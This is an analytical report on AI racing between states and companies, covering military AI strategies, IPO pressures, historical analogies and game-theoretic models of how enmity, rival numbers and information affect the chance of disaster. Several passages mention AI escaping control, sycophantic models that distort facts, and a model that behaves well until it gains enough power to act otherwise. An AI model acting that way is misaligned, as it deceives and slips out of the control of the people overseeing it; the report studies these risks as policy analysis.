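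Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a state chooses to race. In it, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control and threatening human survival. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead, leading to either an uncontrolled system or Chinese dominance. A government that considers these outcomes equally bad will build it, because 10% is less than 20%.

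The answer can change if extinction is worse than foreign domination. Suppose that a Chinese system would also have a 10% chance of escaping control. If the United States holds back, there is then a 2% chance of loss of control and an 18% chance of Chinese dominance. If loss of control means extinction, the United States should hold back as long as it considers extinction more than 2.25 times as bad as Chinese dominance. Most people probably consider it that much worse, but a national security council may not think about the problem this way.

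Rendall and colleagues think that a state might risk nuclear war rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. President Kennedy later put the chance of war at between one in three and even. Rendall and colleagues also expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction as long as they lack concrete evidence of it, which may lead them to underestimate the risk of rogue AI. A leader who took military competition with China seriously but found rogue AI far-fetched would ignore the half of *The Manhattan Trap*'s argument that concerns rogue AI.

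A bigger gap is that the argument covers only AI systems that would give a state a decisive advantage. An AI system that makes an air force 20% more effective would be well worth having in a war, and losing control of it would probably not end the world. States could have good reasons to rush such systems into use one after another, each slightly more capable and harder to control than the last.

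### The first atomic test and the first Covid vaccines

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The explosion might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, which would release more heat and spread the reaction around the world. His colleague Hans Bethe soon calculated that this was extremely unlikely. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin explained why in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946), finished a year after the first test. Hot air would lose energy as radiation faster than the reactions could replace it. They still wanted more work on the question, because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support.

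Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the American bomb project, told the writer Pearl Buck in 1959 that he would have stopped if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million. He said it had turned out to be slightly lower. Katzke and Futerman quote his view that it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Bethe later disputed the story, saying that nobody had found a small probability of disaster, because the physics ruled it out.

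If Compton's account is right, an official who feared a German bomb would accept an expected loss of about 7,000 lives, or three millionths of the world's population at the time. The 10% risk in Katzke and Futerman's example is more than 30,000 times larger than Compton's limit. His limit is encouraging because it shows that people in a desperate war can still accept very little risk. But the physicists could calculate their risk, and there is no comparable calculation for what a new AI model will do. It is less encouraging that the project tested its bomb in July 1945, after Germany had surrendered in May. The war with Japan continued, but almost none of the scientists left the project after the defeat of the rival that had prompted the race.

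The first Covid vaccines allow a more direct comparison between states and companies. A vaccine normally has to pass a final trial on tens of thousands of people. China's military approved a vaccine from the company CanSino for its own use in June 2020, after a mid-stage trial of 508 people. Russia approved Sputnik V for the public on 11 August, after trials on 76 people. By November, the state-owned company Sinopharm had given its vaccines to nearly a million people in China under emergency rules, before its final trials were complete.

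In September, nine Western drug companies, including Pfizer, Moderna and AstraZeneca, publicly promised not to seek approval until a final trial had shown that their vaccines were safe and worked. Pfizer and BioNTech tested theirs on about 43,000 people and received American emergency approval on 11 December, four months after Russia's decision. The companies waited even though they were competing for an enormous market and President Trump was pressing for a vaccine before the November election.

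Fear of lawsuits cannot explain much of this caution, because American law protected Covid vaccine makers from nearly all of them. But the companies had to satisfy strict regulators, and a bad vaccine could have damaged sales of their other products for years. Frontier AI developers have no comparable regulator. Russia and China skipped tests because they wanted to save lives, reopen their economies and gain prestige, which shows that governments may do so even without a military threat. Sputnik V seems to have worked well, though Russia could not have known in August that it would. Early results from its final trial showed an efficacy of 91.6%, although some scientists questioned the data.

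### What armed forces have written about AI

The American military has been unusually clear that it will accept risk from AI for the sake of speed. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the defence department, told senior commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It told officials to approach risk "as if we were at war", and wanted the newest AI models in military use within 30 days of their public release. It listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to rapid use, and set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not written into law.

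The department did not define "imperfect alignment". In the same memorandum, it complained about models with "ideological 'tuning'" and about companies' limits on military use, which it later disputed with Anthropic. It may have been thinking of models that refuse orders as well as models with goals of their own. Even on the mildest reading, it judged delay to be worse than a system that did not do quite what its users wanted.

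The United States was not fighting another great power in January 2026, so its officials adopted a wartime attitude to risk ("as if we were at war") because they feared a rival. The 30-day rule ties military risk to commercial racing, because if a company cuts its safety tests short to launch sooner, the armed forces may be using the model a month later.

The US Department of the Navy has since adopted the same judgement about speed and alignment in its own strategy, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. It wants AI agents on warships that keep working when the enemy jams communications, even though people ashore could not correct them then. An "AI War Council" would approve wartime changes to the deployment rules in advance. The Decoder also reports that the Pentagon's general AI platform grew from 80,000 daily users at its launch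 in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026.

There is only a little evidence of how closely states follow their strategies in practice. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The auditors surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six had identified risks in using their systems in the field, four said their requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment.

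Most of the ten teams had at least begun to follow the principles, and some projects were at an early stage. The office that teaches the principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February. This looks more like neglect than a deliberate decision to accept danger, but an order to put speed first may lead to this kind of neglect.

Chinese military writing puts much more emphasis on control. War on the Rocks' *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* reports a search of more than 145,000 articles in the People's Liberation Army's official newspaper. The number of articles in which writers insisted that a human commander has the final say over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Most of this increase came from the growth in articles about AI, from 967 to 2,513, so the share insisting on human control rose only from about 5% to 6%. The search relied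 on keywords, which can miss an article's meaning.

In June 2026 the same newspaper warned of a more specific fault, sycophancy (Liu, 2026, *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*). A sycophantic model alters the facts to suit its user's opinions, which could be disastrous for a general who already expects to win. China's defence ministry spokesman, Jiang Bin, has also warned of loss of control, saying that giving algorithms power over life and death risked "technological runaway" (TRT World, *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*). He was criticising the United States, so the remark is weak evidence of what China would do itself.

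Other Chinese officers want to go faster. According to Dmytro Syzov's (2026) Ukrainian article *Chinese Military Confirms the Leading Role of Artificial Intelligence in Future Wars*, Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who runs an army engineering university, wrote in a leading military journal that AI should automate decisions in real time. Xi Jinping called for wider military use of AI and autonomous systems in July. China's insistence on human control may also have more to do with politics than with misalignment. War on the Rocks argues that Xi does not fully trust his commanders, five of whom he has removed from the top military commission since 2022, and hopes that AI can make up for their weaknesses. If the party worries about disloyal generals, it has good reason to worry about disobedient AI too, but it might still prefer AI to the generals.

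### Smaller wars

Most of this debate is about the United States and China, but governments in smaller wars could face just as much pressure. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, consider whether civil wars, proxy wars and wars involving smaller states make people more likely to lose control of advanced AI. They suggest three ways this could happen. A government short of time and soldiers may deploy a system before it is safe. In a long war, it may also let AI replace missing officials in intelligence work and decision-making, which would give a misaligned system more information and power. And when many AI systems and people interact in the confusion of a war, failures become harder to notice, trace and stop.

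Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative part of their work. They estimate probabilities for other dangers of small wars, such as terrorism, but give none for loss of control because any number would be falsely precise. All three possibilities depend on smaller states or armed groups getting AI capable enough to escape control, perhaps through open-weight models. Each could also be weak. For example, AI might help officials without replacing them, and better monitoring might expose failures sooner.

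A useful objection to the view that military threat leads states to accept unsafe AI is that armies want weapons that behave predictably, even in large wars. An officer has an obvious reason to reject a system that might attack the wrong target. This caution should protect against faults that appear in exercises or early in a war, but it would do much less against a model that behaved well until it had enough power to behave differently.

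## Time horizons of investors, companies, elected governments and governments at war

A three-month delay for safety testing takes up about 6% of an American president's term, but the whole interval between models for a company that releases a flagship model every three months. This is why people usually expect states to find waiting easier than companies do. However, a state at war may have only weeks to act, and some companies have owners who can plan decades ahead.

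| Who | Timetable | Approximate length in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Venture capital fund | Raising money to returning it | 10 years |
| Frontier developer | One flagship model to the next | Two or three months |
| Company going public | Confidential filing to first trade | Five and a half months for Anthropic, seven to 12 planned for OpenAI |
| Listed American company | One financial report to the next | Three months |
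| Elected American politician | One election to the next | Two years (House), four (president) or six (Senate) |
| Government in a wartime emergency | Start of the danger to rescue or defeat | Weeks or months |

### Funds and flagship models

A venture capital fund buys shares in young companies and usually has about ten years to sell them and repay its own investors. Khosla Ventures put $50 million into OpenAI in 2018–19, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public*, and OpenAI still has not listed its shares. The firm's founder, Vinod Khosla, says people should judge the AI race over the next two to five years, not by quarterly sales. He has an interest in saying so, because OpenAI's sales have fallen behind Anthropic's, but a short delay does cost a fund very little. An investment that grows tenfold over seven years earns 39% a year, or 37% if it takes three months longer. The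 fund loses much more if a rival takes the market in the meantime, or if share prices fall before the company can list.

The company itself is in more of a hurry, because a frontier model earns most of its money soon after release. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 by the end of November. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter. It also cites Morningstar data showing that the price of processing text with AI fell by 97% between the end of 2024 and October 2026, which is about 15% a month.

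Prices for the best models fall less than that. Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by only 20% in September, and customers use more AI as it gets cheaper. Even so, delaying a model by three months for more tests may remove half of its best-selling period. Customers might keep paying for the previous model while they wait, but Muppidi and Hirsch point out in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and could leave at any time. Five customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

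### The Anthropic and OpenAI listings

A company about to sell shares to the public has a further reason to hurry, or at least to look successful, while investors decide what it is worth. Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public by early June 2026, when Garfinkle (2026) wrote in Fortune that it seemed to want to do so before OpenAI. It published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for investors, on 26 October, and trading began on 19 November. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the shares sold for $83 and ended the first day at $97.17. Together with a private sale to companies including Google and Microsoft, the offering raised more than $107 billion.

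Amodei called for pacing during these preparations. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, noted that his essay appeared the day after news of the listing plans. It quoted a Beijing analyst, Zhang Xiaorong, who thought that talk of a slowdown could make weaker revenue growth look like "responsible leadership". Growth did weaken, from 145% in the second quarter to about 45% in the third. But Anthropic also told investors that its safety measures might slow its progress relative to less careful rivals. That warning seems unlikely to raise its share price, though the law requires companies to disclose such risks. Anthropic did not promise an expensive pause, however. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

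OpenAI also filed confidentially in June but then postponed its listing. In September its head, Sam Altman, said that concerns about safety made this "an ill-advised moment to go public" and that the company felt no pressure to do so. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, wondered whether it was easier to talk about future catastrophes than about present difficulties. The difficulties have since grown. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal forecast. Stephan (2026), in *Finanzierungsprobleme werfen Fragen zum OpenAI-IPO auf*, reports that OpenAI has also cut its latest fundraising from $30 billion to at most $20 billion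 and now plans to list in the first half of 2027.

On 3 December OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told employees to concentrate on revenue in preparation for going public, even though postponing the listing should have given the company more time for safety work. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* that the company's main measure of success would be "time-discounted revenue", which gives expected future revenue less weight the later it arrives. At a discount rate of 20% a year, for example, $100 expected in two years counts as $69 today.

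Such a measure isn't necessarily bad for safety, because an accident that would drive away customers in 2028 lowers it now. Brockman also told staff to resist any financial pressures "which get in the way of the mission", according to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*. But he called two years an extremely long time in AI and wanted most projects to aim for about six months, according to *OpenAI's Sprint to an IPO* (2026) from the Chinese news site ifeng. A three-month delay for safety would take up half of a six-month schedule.

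### What finance chiefs give up to meet a target

The pressure continues after a listing because American companies normally report results every three months. Most of Anthropic's earlier shareholders must also wait up to 180 days before they can sell all their shares, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Many employees and early investors will therefore care especially about the share price in May 2027.

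For *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005), John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed and interviewed more than 400 executives, most of them finance chiefs, about what they do under this kind of pressure. To meet an earnings target, 80% said they would cut spending on areas such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% would delay a new project even if this slightly reduced the company's value. To report smoother earnings, 78% would give up some long-term value, though most of them only a little. The executives said that investors tend to treat a narrow miss as a sign that the company is hiding worse problems.

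Safety testing, like maintenance, adds to this quarter's costs, while its benefit is that an accident doesn't happen. But the survey was mainly about profits, and investors in AI companies currently care more about growth. The survey also doesn't show that the stock market makes managers impatient, since managers of unlisted companies might behave the same way. John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist compared listed and unlisted American companies in *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (2015). They found that listed companies invested less than similar unlisted ones, especially in industries where share prices react strongly to earnings news. Anthropic's listing may therefore make the company somewhat less patient, and OpenAI's may have the same effect next year.

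### Elections and emergencies

Politicians have years between elections, but they don't necessarily use the time to prevent disasters. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found that American voters reward the president's party for relief spending after a disaster but not for spending on preparation, even though it estimated that a dollar spent on preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. AI safety might attract more votes than flood defences, because many people are already worried about AI. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) suggests that AI may have contributed to the Democrats' large gains in the midterm elections of November 2026. However, it describes the winners as sceptical of data centres, and politicians can be sceptical of data centres without worrying about misalignment.

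Some states plan well beyond the next election. After a flood killed more than 1,800 people in 1953, Dutch governments of several parties spent over 40 years building barriers against the sea. China aims to have a "world-class" military by the middle of this century.

An emergency can shorten such plans to a few weeks. In May 1940, as the German army advanced through France, Britain gave priority to five types of aircraft that its factories could already build. Monthly fighter production nearly doubled between April and July, but the decision delayed the heavy bombers that Britain wanted for later in the war. This was probably sensible, because a better bomber in 1942 would not have helped Britain if it had lost in 1940. A government in the same position today could use the same reasoning to deploy an AI model that might help it win a battle this month, despite the risk that the model would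 escape control next year.

War does not always shorten a government's time horizon. The United States spent three years developing the atomic bomb during the Second World War, and it could wait because it was in no danger of being conquered. A government's horizon shortens when it expects to lose soon. A country at peace can also adopt a wartime timetable. The Pentagon, for example, aims to put new models into military use within 30 days, which is less than the time between model releases.

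### The price of a three-month delay

A made-up example shows how these differences can lead to different decisions. Suppose that three more months of testing would cut the chance of disaster by one percentage point, and that a disaster would destroy everything the company or state values. The extra safety is then worth 1% of that value, so the delay is worthwhile only if

3 × monthly cost of delay < 1%

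The most that anyone should pay is therefore about a third of a percent a month. The figures below are illustrative, not estimates.

| | Monthly cost of delay | Cost of three months | Value of extra safety | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company in a race | 1% | 3% | 1% | Ships |
| State at war | Risk of defeat rises by 2 points | 6% | 1% | Deploys |
| State at peace | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | Waits |

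With peace, the state's loss from waiting falls from 6% to 0.3%, so the state waits. The company has the same customers and rivals as before, so it still loses 3% by waiting and still deploys.

The table assumes that defeat would be as bad as a disaster. If defeat were less than a sixth as bad, even the state at war should wait. The table also assumes that deploying the model would completely stop the risk of defeat from rising. If the model only halved the increase, waiting would add 3% to the risk of defeat, and the state would still deploy. A leader who expects to lose office or worse after a defeat may accept an even higher risk than these sums imply.

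The company's assumed loss of 1% a month is a guess. OpenAI's latest fundraising valued it at $1.25 trillion, 11% less than the minimum it had wanted in September, before its sales stalled. That drop was much faster than 1% a month, but the Nasdaq index fell by about as much between early October and Anthropic's listing, so weak sales may explain little of it. A company with a clear lead or customers on long contracts might lose less than a third of a percent a month, and would then also wait. Most of the company's 3% loss is business that would go to its rivals. That is not a loss to society as a whole, and the company would keep most of that business under a common rule.

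The first three months of extra testing would probably find more faults than the next three. The state at peace should keep waiting until another three months would cut the chance of disaster by less than 0.3 percentage points, so peace would make testing longer but not endless.

### Founders who can outlast a legislature

Anthropic's founders have unusual freedom to be patient, although the example treats companies as impatient. They control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, however many shares they sell. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic elects four of its seven directors, but Mowshowitz notes that the founders can overrule the trust with the employees' support. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also weigh its shareholders' profits against the long-term benefit of humanity. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company more or less indefinitely,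 whereas members of the House of Representatives face election every two years.

The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) objects that ordinary shareholders have no say and must trust the founders to do the right thing. This is a drawback, but it also prevents shareholders from forcing the company to launch a model early. Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most of Meta's votes, kept spending more than $10 billion a year on virtual reality after Meta's share price fell by almost two-thirds in 2022. Founders with this much power could also choose to spend the money on safety.

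However, voting control does not protect them from customers or suppliers. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing power. It must pay $69.8 billion of this within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Since it held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments even before the listing, it could easily survive a three-month delay, but not several years without growth. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company also admits in its prospectus that new models may arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them.

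A long time horizon can encourage racing as well as caution. Founders who think about 2050 should worry more about a disaster in 2030 than investors who plan to sell next year do. But they should also put more value on a lead that might last until 2050. Mowshowitz says Anthropic claims in the prospectus that it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI. A government that plans for decades may likewise race in peacetime because it believes that whoever builds superintelligence first will stay ahead permanently.

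## How the number of rivals, their enmity and their information affect safety

The example of the three-month delay treated rivals' behaviour as fixed. In a real race, a company that skips its tests gives its rivals a reason to skip theirs, and they may all end up taking more risk than any of them wanted. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to work out how large this effect is, and several later studies of AI races build on that model.

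In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which reflects its talent and resources and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ. Each team also chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

score = c − s

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The other teams' precautions make no difference, because only the winner deploys an AI.

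A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. An enmity of 0.4 means that a team considers a rival's success 40% as bad as a disaster, as Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*.

The number µ measures how much capability matters compared with taking risks. A team that drops all its precautions adds 1 to its score. If µ is 0.5, even the weakest possible team can beat a strong, careful one by dropping its precautions, but if µ is 5, doing so seldom changes who wins.

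### How much safety the teams choose

Armstrong and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All n teams then choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this case, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

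Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε. This raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so each extra win is worth the difference, es, and the team gains εes/µ in all. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/n. The teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost:

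es/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en)

If µ is larger than en, they choose complete safety.

A team that knows its own capability, but not its rivals', can set its safety level accordingly. A strong team can take precautions and still probably win, while a weak one has to take risks to have a chance. In equilibrium, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), where n is the number of teams and e is their enmity.

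When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes as many precautions as it can without tempting the runner-up to overtake. If the leader has a capability advantage of Δ and a safety level of s, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff from overtaking. If it accepts defeat, it can expect (1 − e)s, where e is its enmity towards the leader. It will accept defeat as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader sets s at Δ/e.

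Armstrong and colleagues then averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have, which gives the overall chance of disaster.

| What each team knows | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en) |
| Its own capability | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) |

Because safety cannot exceed 1, the formulas change when µ is large. If teams know only their own capability and µ is above en − e + 1, the chance of disaster is (en − e + 1)^n/((n + 1)µ^n). If capabilities are public and µ is above e, the chance of disaster is the formula in the table plus (µ − e)^(n + 1)/(e(n + 1)µ^n).

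### Five companies or two hostile states

We can use these formulas to compare five companies with a mild enmity of 0.4 to two states with the maximum enmity of 1. When µ is 0.5, the chances of disaster are as follows.

| | Nothing known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five companies, e = 0.4 | 75% | 84% | 79% |
| Two states, e = 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |

When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the race between five mildly hostile companies is as dangerous as the race between two bitterly hostile states, because enmity (e) times the number of teams (n) is 2 in both. Enmity increases what a team gains by cutting corners. Having more rivals reduces what it can expect to lose, because its carelessness can cause a disaster only if it wins, and a team with many rivals probably won't. When all capabilities are public, the companies' race is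 a little safer than the states', because the risk then depends on e(n + 1), which is 2.4 for the companies and 3 for the states.

Adding rivals can make a race safer. When teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, only weak teams take risks, and with many teams the winner is unlikely to be weak. At an enmity of 0.5 and a capability importance (µ) of 5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1% with five.

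Nobody knows how to measure µ, so the percentages are not forecasts. If µ were 2 instead of 0.5, both the companies and the states would choose complete safety in the no-information case.

The enmity of 0.4 is also doubtful, because few executives would think losing to Google was 40% as bad as human extinction. If µ is 0.5 and nobody has any information, five companies choose complete safety when their enmity is 0.1 or less, and two states do so at 0.25 or less. Companies that really feared extinction should therefore hardly race. Those that do race may not believe in the danger, or may have a smaller disaster in mind. Bova and colleagues mention a disaster that leads governments to ban the technology, and losing to a rival could easily be 40% as bad as that for a company.

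Companies could also lower their enmity by agreeing to share the profits from winning. Bova and colleagues studied a "windfall clause", under which every developer promises to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. If the five companies promised half and valued those causes no more than a rival's success, their effective enmity would fall from 0.4 to 0.25, and the risk without information would fall from 75% to 60%. The promise would take effect only if every company signed, and a company that AI had made very powerful might not keep it.

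### Six developers in two countries

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that every team feels the same enmity towards every other. An American developer, or at least its government, presumably minds losing to a Chinese developer more than losing to another American one. Armstrong and colleagues did not work out this case, but when nobody knows anyone's capability, it needs only a small change to their formula. A team that cuts corners is equally likely to take the win from any of its rivals, so e becomes its average enmity towards them.

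Suppose two hostile countries have three developers each, and µ is 1. Each developer has an enmity of 0.4 towards each of its two domestic rivals and 0.9 towards each of its three foreign rivals, an average of 0.7.

| | Developers | Average enmity | Enmity × developers | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies race, states hostile | 6 | 0.7 | 4.2 | 76% |
| Companies race, states at peace | 6 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 58% |
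| One project in each country, states hostile | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 44% |
| One project in each country, states at peace | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0% |

Peace raises the chance of avoiding disaster from 24% to 42%, but most of the risk remains. Merging each country's developers into one project helps more, even though the only rivalry left is the bitter one between countries. A national project wins half the time, compared with a sixth for a separate developer, so it bears much more of the danger it creates. Peace and merger together remove the risk completely.

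Peace reduces the risk more than merger only if the number of developers times domestic enmity is less than twice the foreign enmity. With six developers and a foreign enmity of 0.9, domestic enmity would have to be below 0.3. The calculation assumes that a merged project is no more hostile than the companies it replaced, which is optimistic if the army runs it. It also leaves out the danger that whoever controls a single national project could take over the country.

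Peace could do even less if everyone knows how far ahead everyone else is. The leader must then worry about whichever rival is most tempted to overtake it. Suppose complete safety would take a year of extra work, and the leading American company is six months ahead of its nearest Chinese rival but only a month ahead of another American company. By the same reasoning as before, the Chinese rival's temptation limits the leader's safety to 56% (half a year divided by an enmity of 0.9), and the American rival's limits it to 21% (a twelfth of a year divided by 0.4). The lower limit applies, so peace would not make the leader any more careful.

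If the Chinese company were the leader's only rival, peace would let the leader choose complete safety. But three other American companies were ahead of the best Chinese developer at the end of November 2026.

### Luck and secrecy

In the Armstrong model, the team with the highest score always wins. Research also involves luck, which Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They studied two states with scores k₁ and k₂, and gave the first state a chance of winning equal to

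exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂))

The parameter m is the "decisiveness" of the race. When m is 0, each state is equally likely to win, and as m rises, the chance that the state with the higher score wins approaches 100%. For example, a state with a lead of 0.1 has a 65% chance of winning when m is 6 and an 88% chance when m is 20.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting a few corners then greatly improves a competitor's chance of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a race becomes more decisive when researchers move from searching for an idea that works to improving a technology they already understand. They give the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939–40, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing their results. By 1942 the American government could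 forecast fairly well when it would have a bomb, and it spent heavily to get there first.

Luck also changes the effect of information. Armstrong and colleagues had found that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, and that bitter rivals are generally safer if they keep their capabilities secret from each other. Emery-Xu and colleagues confirmed that knowing nothing is at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability, but found that secrecy between rivals is safer only in very decisive races.

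States that learn about each other's progress may find that they are far apart, in which case the weaker one has little reason to take risks and the stronger one doesn't need to rush. They may instead find that they are close and cut corners on safety to get ahead. In a decisive race, the second effect is stronger. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9, openness was safer when m was below about 6.

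Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with four historical cases. In the 1950s Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States rushed to build more missiles. By 1961 the United States had 40 long-range missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had four. Sputnik, by contrast, was a real and visible achievement, and it started a race because the two countries were closely matched. Argentina and Brazil had the skill to build nuclear weapons but were known to be far behind, and they chose not to race. South Africa hid its nuclear programme and did not provoke a race.

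These cases illustrate the theory but hardly test it, because the researchers chose each case to fit one combination of secrecy and distance. The American response to Khrushchev also shows that fear made the country build more missiles, but not that it made the country build them less safely.

Companies racing in public reveal much more about their capabilities than military projects do, because customers and rivals can test their products. It is therefore hard to say which kind of race is safer in this respect without knowing how decisive the race is. Secrecy can also make a race harder to stop. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms that choose how far to push a dangerous technology. In the model, firms that would stop if their rivals did can end up in a war of attrition because they cannot monitor one another properly.

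### Races with more than one winner

Another weak assumption is that only the winner can cause a disaster. Dozens of companies have deployed AI models, and a careless company in tenth place could release a dangerous one.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which the loser's precautions matter. They found that both states then take fewer precautions, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution and hopes the other will be careful. If the winner's and loser's precautions matter equally, two states with an enmity of 1 would be half as safe under their formula for the no-information case. In the earlier example, this would raise the chance of disaster from 75% to almost 88%. With an enmity of 0.4, safety would fall by only a fifth.

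This makes the Armstrong model look too optimistic about AI. It also weakens the case for a large lead, since a leader that uses its lead to be careful cannot prevent a disaster caused by someone else.

### Races that last for years

Teams in the Armstrong model choose their precautions once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) studies a race in which two states learn more about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. If a state waits long enough, the technology becomes safe, but the other state may win first.

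In the Armstrong model with public capabilities, a bigger lead always makes the race safer. Stafford and colleagues found that this depends on the enmity and capabilities of the state that is behind. If enmity is moderate, or if that state has little chance of winning even by cutting corners, it waits. But if enmity is high and the state is fairly capable, it may deploy a system it barely understands, because it would probably lose if it waited. Catching up would make it more careful, since it could then get the same performance from a system it understood better.

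A hostile China six or seven months behind might therefore be more dangerous than a hostile China that had caught up. American controls on chip exports could make the race safer if they left China too far behind to gamble, or more dangerous if they left it close enough to do so. Stafford and colleagues warn against using their model to give general advice about helping or hindering a rival. They think reducing enmity may be a better approach, and in their model lower enmity never increases the risk.

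Making a technology safer can increase the risk of disaster, because states may respond by deploying it sooner or in a more powerful form. In one example, with enmity set at 0.3, both states avoid the most powerful version if it has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, and always use it if the chance is below about 17%. A safety improvement that cut the chance from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because both states would start using that version. Safety research is more likely to help bitter enemies, since they might have deployed the dangerous version anyway.

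The length of the race also affects safety. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) simulated developers who earn a little in every round, compete for a huge final prize and tend to copy whoever does best. Unsafe developers moved 1.5 times as fast as safe ones but might suffer a setback and lose everything.

When the final prize was close, unsafe development took over unless the chance of a setback was above about 78%. Yet whenever that chance was above 33%, the developers would have been better off if all of them had been safe. When the prize was far away, the steady income mattered more, and safe developers did better even with a 60% chance of a setback.

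This is a reason to expect more caution from a company that depends on regular sales than from a state that hopes for a decisive military advantage next year. A company whose investors are mainly betting on superintelligence would be more like the state.

### Unequal losses and the limits of peace

The Armstrong model also assumes that a disaster is equally bad for everyone. Emery-Xu and colleagues let states differ, on the theory that democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do. In their model, a careful state takes more risks against a careless rival than it would against another careful one. Similarly, if limited liability makes one company less afraid of disasters, its rivals should take more risks too.

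The Armstrong model also assumes that a disaster does a fixed amount of harm. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries and measures the harm from uncontrolled AI separately from the winner's advantage. In this model, a bad enough disaster can outweigh the benefit of a risky win, however hostile the countries are.

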